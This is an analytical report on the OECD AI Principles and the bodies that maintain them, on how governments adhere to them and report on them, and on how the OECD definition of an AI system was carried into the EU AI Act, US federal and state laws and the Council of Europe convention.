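# The OECD AI Principles and the Working Party on AI Governance: influence and track record

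## What the OECD AI Principles are and who looks after them

The OECD AI Principles are ten short statements on artificial intelligence. Five set out values for everyone involved in developing and using AI, and five are policy recommendations to governments on how to support and steer it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich democracies, adopted them on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. All ten are in one legal text, the Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation), which the OECD revised in November 2023 and again in May 2024. A group of government delegates, the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), looks after the text day to day.

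### A commitment without legal force

The OECD was founded in 1961. Governments use it to compare policies, learn what has worked elsewhere and coordinate their rules, mostly out of public view. Salzman noted in *The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development's Role in International Law* that even international lawyers tend to have only a vague idea of its work. Yet it has produced around 460 legal instruments.

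The OECD's top decision-making body is its Council, where ambassadors from the member countries sit with the European Commission. The Council can adopt Decisions or Recommendations, and notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explain the difference. A Decision is legally binding on every member except those that abstained when the Council adopted it. A Recommendation has no legal force, but it is a political commitment that each Adherent is expected to do its best to implement. An Adherent is a government that has made the commitment, whether or not it belongs to the OECD; there were 47 by May 2024, counting the European Union. Recommendations are what lawyers call soft law, meaning rules that states or companies agree to follow but that no court or regulator can enforce directly.

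The difference between a Decision and a Recommendation is smaller than it sounds, because neither carries sanctions. Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023) attributes the influence of both to peer pressure. But a Decision sets an obligation that a member has either met or not, while under a Recommendation other governments can only argue that the member has not tried hard enough.

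The OECD presents this looseness as an advantage. *Evolving with innovation*, a post on its AI policy blog, defends non-binding principles by arguing that countries differ and each can adapt the text to its own conditions at a manageable pace. That is a fair reason for governments to sign, but the same flexibility makes it hard to establish later that a government has fallen short.

### The ten principles

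In plain words, and in their current version, the five values-based principles are:

- 1.1: Use AI for the benefit of people and the planet, including to reduce inequality and protect the environment.
- 1.2: Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy, throughout a system's life.
- 1.3: Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and give those it affects enough information to understand and challenge its outputs.
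- 1.4: Make systems robust, secure and safe, even under foreseeable misuse, and keep the means to override or retire them.
- 1.5: Answer for how a system works, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage its risks at every stage.

The five recommendations to governments are:

- 2.1: Invest in AI research, open datasets and open-source tools.
- 2.2: Build up the data, computing power and networks that AI depends on, and widen access to them.
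- 2.3: Let developers test systems in controlled settings, adapt regulation to AI, and keep national rules compatible.
- 2.4: Teach people the skills to work with AI, and support workers whom it displaces.
- 2.5: Cooperate across borders on AI, including on technical standards and on ways to measure progress.

Only governments adhere to the principles, but most of the values-based principles concern what "AI actors" should do. An AI actor is any organisation or person with an active role in building, deploying or operating an AI system. The Council recommends that Adherents promote and implement the principles, and separately "calls on" all AI actors to do the same. The text therefore covers companies that build AI, even if they have made no commitment to follow it.

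The Principles contain no list of prohibitions, and qualifiers soften most of the duties. Developers should provide information "appropriate to the context" and in keeping with the state of the art, and governments "should consider" public investment. An engineer would have to decide what these sentences require of a particular product before testing it against them. The recommendations to governments also lean towards promoting AI. Regulation appears mainly in 2.3, where the stated purpose of adapting it is to encourage innovation and competition in trustworthy AI. The preamble includes the hope that companies will compete on trustworthiness in the global market.

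### Drafting and revisions

The OECD's work on AI began with a foresight forum in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 the committee now called the Digital Policy Committee agreed to convene a group of experts to work out what a set of principles should contain. More than 50 people took part, from governments, companies, universities, trade unions, civil society and the technical community. The OECD's list of participants includes officials from Russia and Singapore, which are not member countries. The group had the same acronym, AIGO, as the later working party. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. As well as scoping the principles, it developed a common description of an AI system and the stages of its life cycle, which the OECD later published.

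The governments on the committee then turned the experts' paper into a draft Recommendation, approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, and sent it to the Council, which adopted it at ministerial level that May. The whole process took a year. In June the leaders of the G20, a forum of major economies that includes China, India and Russia, welcomed G20 AI Principles drawn from the Recommendation.

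The November 2023 revision changed only the definition of an "AI system". The Council clarified, among other things, that the term covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, and that some systems keep changing after release. The principles themselves did not change until May 2024, when ministers approved a broader update.

For that update the OECD relied on its own five-year review, the 2024 implementation report, in which the OECD (2024) went through the ten principles one at a time and explained what it wanted to change. The number and order of the principles survived. Inside them, the main changes were these:

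| Principle | What the 2024 revision changed |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | Added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability |
| 1.2 | Put privacy, human rights and the rule of law in the heading; added misinformation and misuse |
| 1.3 | Spelled out what information to provide, including a system's limitations and data sources |
| 1.4 | Added mechanisms to override, repair or retire a system, and to protect the integrity of information |
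| 1.5 | Took over traceability and risk management from 1.4; added responsible business conduct, labour rights and intellectual property |
| 2.1–2.5 | Added open-source tools, compatible governance across borders and social protection for displaced workers, among smaller edits |

The override clause matters most for advanced AI. The OECD linked it to discussions about humans losing control of AI systems, a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. *Evolving with innovation* presents the principles as addressing tangible risks, such as cyberattacks and privacy violations, and leaves hypothetical scenarios to the OECD's foresight work. The clause fits poorly with that account, because loss of control shaped the text even though many governments considered it hypothetical in 2024. The clause is also weakly drafted, since it says mechanisms "should be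 in place, as appropriate" without specifying who should build them or who judges what is appropriate. Principle 1.5 partly fills this gap by making AI actors accountable for respecting the other principles according to their roles.

Some of the 2024 edits expanded a principle in one respect and weakened it in another. The 2019 version of principle 1.3 called for plain information about the factors and logic behind a decision, so that people harmed by the decision could challenge it. The 2024 version adds the sources of the data, but calls for this explanation only "where feasible and useful". A separate line still calls for enough information to let people challenge a decision, but omits the words about plain language.

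The next review must reach the Council by May 2029, five years after the revision, and later reviews must follow at least every ten years. That is a relaxed timetable for a text that needed two revisions in its first five years, but the Council can act sooner, as it did in 2023.

### AIGO, the Observatory and the expert network

The Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO) reports to the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, which reports to the OECD Council. The committee created AIGO in early 2022 by turning an informal expert group on national AI policies into an official OECD body. Member governments nominate the delegates, who according to the OECD are mainly the officials responsible for national AI policy. The European Commission also takes part, along with four recognised groups that represent business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community.

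The Council's Recommendation gives the committee, working through AIGO, four jobs: to continue the OECD's analysis of AI and improve how it measures AI policy, to write practical guidance, to run a forum where governments exchange experience, and to report on implementation. None of these involves ruling on whether a particular government has kept its commitment. The reporting job is also awkward for AIGO. The committee submitted the 2024 implementation report to the Council through AIGO, so officials who run national AI policies helped judge how well those policies follow the Recommendation.

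Much of the visible output appears on the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website that the OECD launched in February 2020. Its core is a database of national AI policies, filled in by government contact points. The OECD has since added a monitor of AI incidents, which draws on press reports because many incidents never become public in any other way. It has also added a catalogue of tools for making AI trustworthy, which had over 700 entries by early 2024. By December 2026 the site also offered an index of countries' progress in implementing the Recommendation, and it hosted the Hiroshima reporting framework, through which AI developers voluntarily publish how they manage risk. Both are listed alongside the OECD post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* The AI Policy Toolkit, also a later addition, helps officials find examples from other countries. Digital Watch's *OECD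 launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes it as non-prescriptive.

Outside experts contribute to this work through a network that first met in early 2020 and had over 400 members by 2024. Under the terms of reference that the OECD (2024) issued that July, members are unpaid, and each of the network's groups meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. A group may reach its conclusions by "rough consensus", which can mean agreement among little more than half of those taking part. The groups are advisory and cannot take official decisions or issue guidance in the OECD's name. A company's researcher can therefore help to shape an OECD paper on AI risk, but government delegates decide what happens to it.

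### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI, a second intergovernmental body, joined this structure in 2024. Canada and France founded it to bring governments and experts together on practical AI projects, and it launched in June 2020 with fifteen members. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement with the two countries that was due to end in December 2023.

The immediate cause of the merger between the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD's work on AI was an expiring contract. Talks on a replacement failed. A concept note of June 2024 describes the six-month extension that followed, five meetings of a working group, and a choice in March between moving the secretariat out of the OECD and merging (Global Partnership on AI, 2024). The members chose to merge, kept the partnership's name, and announced the result in New Delhi in early July 2024. The merger also spared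 both sides duplicated work and cut the yearly fee for members outside the OECD from €54,000 to €20,000.

The main working body is now the Plenary, which meets twice a year. It agrees the work programme, approves publications and admits new members by consensus, so a single objection can hold up a decision. Above it, a ministerial Council (separate from the OECD Council) sets the general direction and endorses the Plenary's work. A smaller Steering Group prepares work between meetings but makes no decisions. Business, trade unions and civil society can speak in the Plenary but take no part in its decisions. The expert groups of the two bodies that merged have also combined, forming a community of over 500 people.

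Under the new arrangement, Slovakia, which then chaired AIGO, co-chaired the Plenary with India for the rest of 2024, and the countries on AIGO's steering bureau joined the first Steering Group.

All members take part on an equal footing. This matters most to countries outside the OECD, such as India, Senegal and Serbia, which have the same say as France or Japan over the partnership's reports and projects. Only the OECD Council can amend the Recommendation, though, and these countries have no seat on it. The OECD's core budget also pays for most of the secretariat.

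According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, the partnership has 46 member countries plus the European Union. To join, a country must adhere to the Recommendation, supply capable experts and show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights. The ministerial Council welcomed the newest members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, on 20 February 2026 at a meeting in New Delhi that Singapore and South Korea co-chaired. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so the members evidently interpret the human rights condition, and the Recommendation's language on democratic values, somewhat loosely. After the meeting, the Global Partnership on AI (2026) set out a work plan consisting of policy tracking, data on computing power and investment, analysis of AI agents, and improvements to the Hiroshima reporting framework.

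### Four grades of influence

People who call the OECD AI Principles influential may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. A government adheres. Egypt and Peru have done so without belonging to the OECD. Adherence is easy to verify, and it shows that a government was willing to be associated with the text.
2. A government cites the text. Mexico's data protection authority used the principles as a reference when it issued recommendations on personal data and AI. A citation shows that officials knew the text, though they may have reached the same policy without it.
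3. A government or international body borrows the wording. The EU's AI Act, for instance, draws on the OECD's definition of an AI system. Here anyone can lay the two documents side by side, and if the borrowed words end up in a binding law, they acquire a force that they never had in Paris.
4. Someone behaves differently. A developer might hold back a system until its staff can reliably shut it down, or a ministry might drop a tool whose decisions it cannot explain, and would not have done so otherwise.

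Changed behaviour is the hardest to show, because showing it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the Recommendation. The 2024 implementation report rarely includes one. Its examples of how Adherents promote transparency include a French law that requires public bodies to be open about the algorithms they use, but France passed that law in 2016, three years before the OECD AI Principles existed.

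## What governments have signed and what they report

### The Adherents

Forty-two governments backed the Recommendation when the OECD adopted it in May 2019. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they were the 36 countries then in the OECD plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD, which raised its membership to 38 but did not change the number of Adherents.

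By December 2023, 46 countries had adhered to the OECD AI Principles. The OECD's 2024 implementation report named eight from outside its membership: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) puts the kingdom "among 10 non-OECD member states", but those eight and Saudi Arabia make only nine. Either another country had adhered in the meantime or the newspaper's ten includes the European Union, which takes part in the OECD's work but is not a member. The Adherents known by name therefore number 47, or 48 with the EU. Totals of both 46 and 47 circulate for the period before Saudi Arabia adhered because some counts include the EU and others don't.

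The number 46 causes further confusion because it is also the current number of countries in the Global Partnership on AI. All 38 OECD members belong to both groups, but the other countries differ, as the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* makes clear:

| Countries outside the OECD | Adherent | In the Global Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Singapore | Yes | Yes |
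| Egypt, Peru, Romania, Ukraine | Yes | No |
| India, Senegal, Serbia | Not as of December 2023 | Yes |

India, Senegal and Serbia were already in the partnership when it merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, and the requirement to adhere applies to countries seeking to join as new members. If the Saudi newspaper's figure is right, at most one of the three had adhered by June 2025.

Only five countries outside the original 42 are known to have adhered to the principles in the first six years: Egypt, Malta, Singapore, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia. Their decisions are more informative than those of OECD members, which became committed when the Council adopted the text. But a government may have reasons to adhere other than agreement with the principles. Adherence is a condition of joining the Global Partnership on AI, for example, and Saudi Arabia joined eight months after adhering.

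### The five-year review

The 2024 implementation report is the fullest account of what Adherents did next, and governments supplied most of its evidence. Since 2020 the OECD has invited the contact points who supply the Observatory's policy database to report twice a year. By 2024 they covered about 70 jurisdictions. They fill in a structured survey, describing each policy, its budget and the groups it is meant to reach. In December 2023 the OECD also sent AIGO delegates a questionnaire to find out what made the principles hard to implement, whether they were still relevant and how governments had publicised them. The report's methodology section mentions no independent check of the survey or questionnaire answers.

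In January 2024 the database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Adherents and the EU had reported 850 of them. About 290 of the Adherents' initiatives related to research and development (principle 2.1), 400 to data, computing and other infrastructure (2.2), and over 200 to skills and jobs (2.4). These figures add up to more than 850, so the OECD must count some initiatives under more than one principle.

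An "initiative" can be almost anything a government does about AI. The database includes national strategies and temporary measures from the COVID-19 pandemic. The report's examples range from German research centres to Portugal's use of AI against illegal fishing, and include bills that had not yet passed. A count of such different items shows how active governments have been, but not how much any of them spent or achieved. The OECD acknowledged that the available information on research funding was imprecise and hard to compare.

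The OECD concluded for each of the ten principles, in nearly the same words, that the evidence "indicates progress by Adherents". It did not define what would count as a lack of progress or identify any Adherent as falling behind. It gave few figures that would let a reader judge progress. Two examples are that only 59% of OECD countries had a data strategy for their public sector and that half of the Adherents had reported policies on computing infrastructure for AI.

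The details are more mixed than the verdicts. Governments had mostly issued non-binding guidelines on human rights and fairness. Few had mapped how much computing power they had and needed, and few had set up ways to evaluate their own AI strategies. The OECD also found little monitoring of AI's effect on jobs. Two other examples, like the French transparency law, predate the Recommendation. Estonia's language technology programme runs from 2018 to 2027, and the French research programme that the OECD credits with €445 million of funding started in 2018.

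### What the delegates answered

Most Adherents that answered the questionnaire described the effects of adhering as positive, and a few were neutral. They valued the principles as a starting point for national policy and as common ground with other countries. Their main difficulty was turning the values-based principles into practical measures, because the text is broad. Some also lacked technical knowledge, or the money and staff to develop policy.

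Governments asked the OECD for detailed guidance for sectors such as healthcare and finance, training for officials, help with drafting policies, and technical standards and certification based on the principles. Some asked for a way to monitor and benchmark implementation, which suggests that they found the existing survey insufficient. Several also doubted that the principles alone could deal with the risks of advanced AI.

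It is hard to tell how many governments held any of these views, because the OECD summarised the answers with words such as "most", "several" and "some". It gave response numbers only for two charts, both about advanced AI. The chart of top opportunities, which productivity led, had 17 respondents, and the chart of top risks had only seven. Yet the OECD wrote in the accompanying text that "most Adherents" saw cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks. Seven is about 15% of the 46 Adherents, so even a unanimous answer would have shown only what a small minority thought.

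The delegates also had a stake in the result, since many of them run the policies under review. That gave them reason to be positive, so their complaints about vagueness are more believable than their praise.

### National AI strategies

In 2017 only a few countries had a national AI strategy, a government-wide plan for developing and using the technology. By early 2024, 41 Adherents had one and three more were writing theirs. The OECD compared the strategies with its principles and found that most covered inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness. Most also had sections matching all five recommendations to governments, with research and skills among the main priorities.

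This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because a government that had never read the Recommendation would probably still include research and skills in an AI strategy. The evidence would be stronger if many strategies shared an unusual idea from the text, such as the data trusts in principle 2.2, which let people or organisations manage data jointly. The OECD named only one Adherent, the United Kingdom, as having created data trusts.

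Four governments told the OECD of a more direct link between the principles and their own policies. Italy said that its national strategy and its strategic programme for 2022–2024 implement the principles. Korea said it had put them into its strategy, ethical standards and plan for trustworthy AI. Türkiye said it had integrated them into its strategy, while Lithuania said it had included only some of them. Denmark and Ireland had used the principles in public-sector guidelines, which are narrower than national strategies but more relevant to the officials who buy and run AI systems.

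The OECD did not quote these passages or describe how officials drafted them. Of the four strategies, Korea's was most clearly followed by further work. Korea published national AI ethics guidelines in December 2020, a self-assessment checklist for applying them in February 2022, and more detailed versions with examples for particular sectors in April 2023. All of this came after the Recommendation and addresses other Adherents' complaint that broad values are hard to turn into something people can use. It is a plausible case of influence, but the sequence alone does not establish that Korea would have done less without the OECD.

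### The OECD.AI Index

Countries are hard to compare using lists of policies alone. The OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) published on 19 February, is meant to make comparison easier. It combines 28 indicators, some already on the Observatory and some new, into a composite measure for OECD member countries. The indicators fall into five groups, one for each of the recommendations to governments.

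The OECD's technical paper (2026) describes the usual steps for building such a measure. The statisticians first make data from different sources consistent and estimate missing values. They then convert the indicators to a common scale, decide how much weight to give each, and add them up. The component scores run from 0 to 1. Each step involves a judgement that can move a country up or down. If a country has many missing values, for instance, its score depends partly on how the statisticians estimate them, and giving research more weight would favour countries with strong universities.

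On its website, the OECD describes the AI Index as support for monitoring implementation, but says it is "not intended as a country ranking" and is not an absolute measure of implementation. A score can help a government see where it is relatively strong or weak, but it cannot show that the government has done what it promised, because the Recommendation does not specify how much research funding or training is enough.

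The Index also leaves out the values-based half of the OECD AI Principles, as none of its five groups corresponds to the principles on human rights, transparency, safety or accountability. A country could score well by funding laboratories and data centres while its public bodies used systems whose decisions nobody could explain. The omission is understandable because those principles mostly concern the conduct of AI actors, which is much harder to capture in national statistics than a budget or a training scheme. However, the OECD's most systematic measure therefore covers the part of the text that governments had the most reason to carry out anyway.

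In an earlier version of its *AI Index* page, the OECD promised a more ambitious framework that would be based on all ten principles, cover as many countries as possible and be ready in time to inform the 2024 review. The OECD published the Index 21 months after the revision that followed that review. It also leaves out the Adherents outside the OECD, such as Egypt and Peru, where implementation would be hardest for outsiders to judge from other sources.

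Other institutions have nevertheless begun to use the Index. In March 2026 Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank, drew on it for a speech about AI and the euro area economy, and the OECD includes the speech in its list of official citations. The Index is better suited to economic analysis like Lane's than to assessing whether governments respect the values in the Recommendation.

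### Scores from outside the OECD

Outside organisations have tried to measure what the OECD.AI Index leaves out. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) distinguishes indexes that add up figures on AI development and adoption from those that assess governance, ethics and democratic values, often with more qualitative judgements. The OECD.AI Index is mostly of the first kind, although its stated purpose is to track a standard that also covers governance, ethics and democratic values.

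The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, concentrates on democratic values. The first edition of its report, in 2021, covered 30 countries and used 12 metrics. The fifth, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), covers 80 countries in almost 1,500 pages, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants in the group's policy clinics. Unlike the OECD, CAIDP ranks countries openly. Canada, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom ranked highest.

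All five are Adherents, but this is weak evidence of the Recommendation's influence because they are also established democracies, which an index of democratic values would favour even without the Recommendation. A country's scores are also hard to compare over time because CAIDP has revised its metrics to include UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and resolutions by privacy regulators on facial recognition and generative AI.

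CAIDP is independent of the OECD but has its own policy agenda. The recommendations in its 2025 edition include worldwide support for the Council of Europe's AI treaty, bans on systems that undermine human rights, and liability rules. The scores are useful to readers who share those aims, but a government that prefers lighter regulation could reasonably object that a low score reflects a political disagreement.

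*AGILE Index 2025* (2025) is broader, combining policy documents and governance practices with research output and exposure to AI risks. It sorts 40 countries into three tiers. This mix is useful for comparing countries' overall capacity to govern AI, but it makes it even harder to isolate the effect of any one international text.

### Attributing policies to the Recommendation

The OECD sometimes claims more than its survey can support. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* counts over 1,000 initiatives, reported by May 2023, "that follow the OECD AI Principles". But the database includes policies from governments that never adhered to the principles, which made up 170 of its 1,020 entries in January 2024. A government's policy can also match a principle without the government having followed it, and the principles are so broad that most sensible AI policies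 will match at least one.

The same figures allow a rough comparison that the 2024 implementation report does not make. If the 70 jurisdictions include all 46 Adherents and the EU, those 47 had reported an average of about 18 initiatives each, against about seven each for the other 23. The gap could arise because adherence led to more policymaking, because richer countries made more AI policy, or because governments that work closely with the OECD were more diligent about filling in its survey. Most Adherents are both rich and close to the OECD, so the averages cannot separate these explanations.

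Governments may also have an interest in reporting many programmes. The Saudi Gazette article on Saudi Arabia's adherence celebrated the kingdom's ranking of third in the world on the OECD's Observatory, behind the United States and the United Kingdom, but did not specify what the ranking measured. Officials who expect such coverage have a reason to enter every programme that might qualify.

Another difficulty is that governments follow several sets of principles at once. Saudi Arabia, for example, was among the first countries to adopt UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and had completed UNESCO's readiness assessment by the end of 2024, before it adhered to the OECD text. It had also issued guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes. Its adherence looks more like recognition of work already under way than the start of that work.

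The surveys establish that AI policy became a regular part of government after 2019 and that officials in many countries knew the OECD text and found it useful. The statements from Italy, Korea, Türkiye and Lithuania go further by naming particular documents. Showing that the Recommendation changed those documents would require earlier drafts, or an official's account of a provision that the government added or dropped because of it. The OECD could ask for such examples in its next questionnaire.

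## OECD wording in the EU AI Act, US policy and other texts

Governments' reports to the OECD rarely show whether the Recommendation changed a policy. The EU AI Act allows a better test because its drafts are public, so readers can check when each phrase was added. The Act is a binding law, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its rules apply only to what it defines as an "AI system", so whoever supplies that definition helps decide which products the law covers.

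### The definition, clause by clause

The OECD defined an AI system in 2019 and replaced the definition in November 2023. Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act closely follows the newer version.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Same | Same |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", in a separate sentence | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy", in a separate sentence | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", inside the definition |
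| Change after release | Absent | Systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Same as 2023 |
| Process | Can "make" its outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same as 2023 |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | Adds "content" | Same as 2023 |
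| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Same as 2023 |

The OECD made several of the 2023 changes to the definition because of generative AI. A chatbot's essay is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, so the OECD added "content" to the list of outputs. It also stopped requiring that people define a system's objectives, since a system can acquire goals from its training data that nobody wrote down. It made a smaller change, from "real" to "physical", for clarity and to match other international texts.

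The word "infers" matters most to a regulator. Under the 2019 wording, an ordinary payroll program arguably makes decisions for human-defined objectives, but it does not infer how to calculate a salary because a programmer has specified every step.

The Act and the 2023 text differ mainly in how they treat autonomy. The OECD observes only that systems vary in it. EU legislators made autonomy part of the definition, using the OECD's older phrase, so the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treats some independence from human control as a necessary condition. Adaptiveness remains optional because of the word "may". The change probably excludes few systems in practice, because the Commission considers that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand".

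### A sales forecast under the Act

Suppose that a shop's software predicts tomorrow's bread sales by averaging sales over the past month, then orders that many loaves. The Commission divides the definition into seven elements, and six of them cause the program no difficulty:

- It runs on a machine.
- It produces a figure that no person specified, which is enough autonomy.
- It need not adapt after release.
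- It has an explicit objective, to estimate sales.
- Its output is a prediction.
- The prediction influences a physical environment, because bread arrives.

The bread program does not meet the remaining element, inference, so it is outside the Act. It derives its figure from data, but the European Commission excludes systems whose performance can be achieved with a "basic statistical learning rule", and one of its examples is a store's forecast of daily demand based on an average.

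If the shop instead bought a model trained on years of data about sales, weather and local events, the model would fall within the definition. Such a model finds relationships that nobody programmed, as do the energy forecasting systems that the Commission gives as an example of AI.

It is harder to tell whether the Act's definition of an AI system covers linear regression, a standard statistical method that could estimate from past sales how much the price and the day of the week affect demand. *Recital 12* of the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the definition includes machine learning that learns from data "how to achieve certain objectives", which describes regression fairly well. But the Commission mentions linear and logistic regression in a passage on established methods that do not go beyond "basic data processing", and suggests that many years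 of use are a sign that a system belongs in that category. The passage is mainly about software that speeds up or approximates such methods, so it leaves unclear whether an ordinary regression forecast falls under the definition.

Article 3(1) mentions neither performance nor the age of a technique, so a court could reject both tests. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Whether a system meets the definition matters a great deal to a bank that uses logistic regression to score loan applicants, because the Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. It hardly matters in the bread example, because the Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

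The OECD's definition contains no such exclusions. When it presented its explanatory memorandum, the OECD (2024) described the definition as one "for purposes of the recommendation", and an overly broad definition does little harm in a text that nobody can enforce. The EU needed firmer limits and had to set them itself. The Commission still cited the OECD's memorandum when it distinguished the phase in which developers build a system from the phase in which people use it, so the OECD has some influence on how officials interpret the law.

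### How the wording reached Article 3(1)

The Commission used OECD language from the start. Its April 2021 draft, which Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) quotes, covered software that could produce certain outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives", a phrase from the OECD's 2019 definition. But the draft added "content" to the outputs and required that developers had used a technique listed in an annex. The annex covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical approaches, so the bread program might well have counted as AI. The Commission also wanted the power to update the list on its own.

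Member governments thought this was too broad. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2022) deleted the annex and kept only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, to separate AI from "more classical software systems". In this version, an AI system "infers" how to achieve its objectives, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022).

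The European Parliament turned to the OECD more openly. In March 2023 its negotiators agreed on a definition that closely followed the OECD's, according to Akin Gump's *EU Parliament negotiators have reportedly agreed to amend the draft* (2023). Mangin reported in *'AI Act', MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* that several political groups and industry bodies had asked for this alignment. The amendments that Parliament adopted that June called for a definition "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations (European Parliament, 2024). This is much better evidence of OECD influence than a resemblance between two texts, because legislators changed a draft and gave alignment as the reason.

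Parliament's wording was not, however, the OECD's wording of the time. Four phrases that the OECD adopted in November 2023 were already in EU drafts:

| Phrase | In an EU draft by | In the OECD definition from |
|---|---|---|
| "content" | April 2021 (Commission) | November 2023 |
| "infers" | December 2022 (member governments) | November 2023 |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | March 2023 (Parliament) | November 2023 |
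| "physical or virtual environments" | March 2023 (Parliament) | November 2023 |

Twenty-two of the OECD's 38 members are EU countries, and the Commission takes part in AIGO, so ideas could move between the OECD and the EU long before either published them. The dates therefore do not prove that the OECD copied the EU, and Parliament's negotiators may have been working from an unpublished OECD draft. "Infers" also has an earlier OECD precedent, because the 2018–19 expert group had described AI systems as using "model inference". The wording is more accurately described as the product of a shared negotiation than as a finished OECD standard that the EU later adopted.

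The OECD seems to have had the EU's timetable in mind. The background notes to the Recommendation describe 2023 as a "window of opportunity" for updating the definition. The OECD's digital committee and AIGO approved the new text on 16 October, the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November, and the EU's final round of negotiations began on 6 December. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* noted that the new definition was expected to go into the EU's rules, and it did. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2024) says negotiators changed Article 3(1) to align it more closely with the work of international organisations, "notably the OECD". The final Recital 12 gives legal certainty, international convergence and wide acceptance as the reasons for alignment.

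The Act would probably have had a similar definition without the November revision, since most of the elements were already under discussion in Brussels, but the details could have differed. Parliament's March text had neither "infers" nor "content", and its June amendments treated content as a form of prediction. The OECD's most useful contribution may have been to combine the rival phrases in one text that both sides could accept.

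### Federal and state definitions in the United States

The US Congress used OECD wording before the EU had published a draft of its AI Act. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021, repeats the main sentence of the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system almost word for word. Its next sentence, which describes systems that perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models and use "model inference" to formulate options, comes from the longer description by the OECD's 2018–19 expert group. Congress therefore drew on the preparatory work as well as on the Recommendation.

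Another federal definition, in a defence law of August 2018, predates the Recommendation and lists five kinds of AI.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, borrowed more widely from the OECD. In its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, it credited the OECD and an international technical standard for its definition of an AI system. It also adapted the OECD's account of a system's life cycle and, as the OECD pointed out in the 2024 implementation report, used the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems. The scheme helps an organisation work out where in a system's development a risk arises and who should deal with it. This is closer to practical use than a shared definition, although the framework is voluntary.

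Here too, the OECD and NIST may have influenced each other. NIST left out "human-defined" ten months before the OECD did. In 2024 the OECD also simplified its definition of the life cycle, after noting that NIST and later OECD work already used a simpler version.

President Trump's first administration backed the Recommendation in 2019. His second still uses the OECD's wording but has been less supportive of the organisation. The January 2025 executive order on AI leadership adopts the definition in the National AI Initiative Act, and therefore the OECD's 2019 language, without mentioning the Recommendation. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists the OECD among international bodies that have proposed AI governance frameworks, and says that too many such efforts have favoured "burdensome regulations".

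Several states have copied the newer version. Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination and Texas's 2025 law on AI governance both cover machine-based systems that infer from inputs how to generate outputs, for any explicit or implicit objective. California used similar language in its 2025 law on frontier AI, but the definition has little effect there because the amount of computing used in training determines which models count as frontier models.

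### The G20, the Council of Europe and national laws elsewhere

The G20 AI Principles took the OECD's text furthest politically, to China and Russia, neither of which is known to have adhered to the Recommendation itself. In June 2019, G20 ministers supported the five values-based principles but only "took note" of the five recommendations to governments. Despite supporting the principles, China did not use the OECD's definition in its 2023 rules on generative AI, which instead describe the technology by its ability to produce text, images, audio and video.

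The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, came much closer to the OECD text. Its convention on AI keeps both sentences of the 2023 definition, including the separate one on autonomy and adaptiveness, with only small changes such as "may influence" for "can influence". Treaties bind the states that ratify them, so the convention could give the OECD's words legal force well beyond the EU. But it opened for signature in September 2024 and was still not in force two years later. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) presents a draft resolution of 8 September urging governments to ratify the convention.

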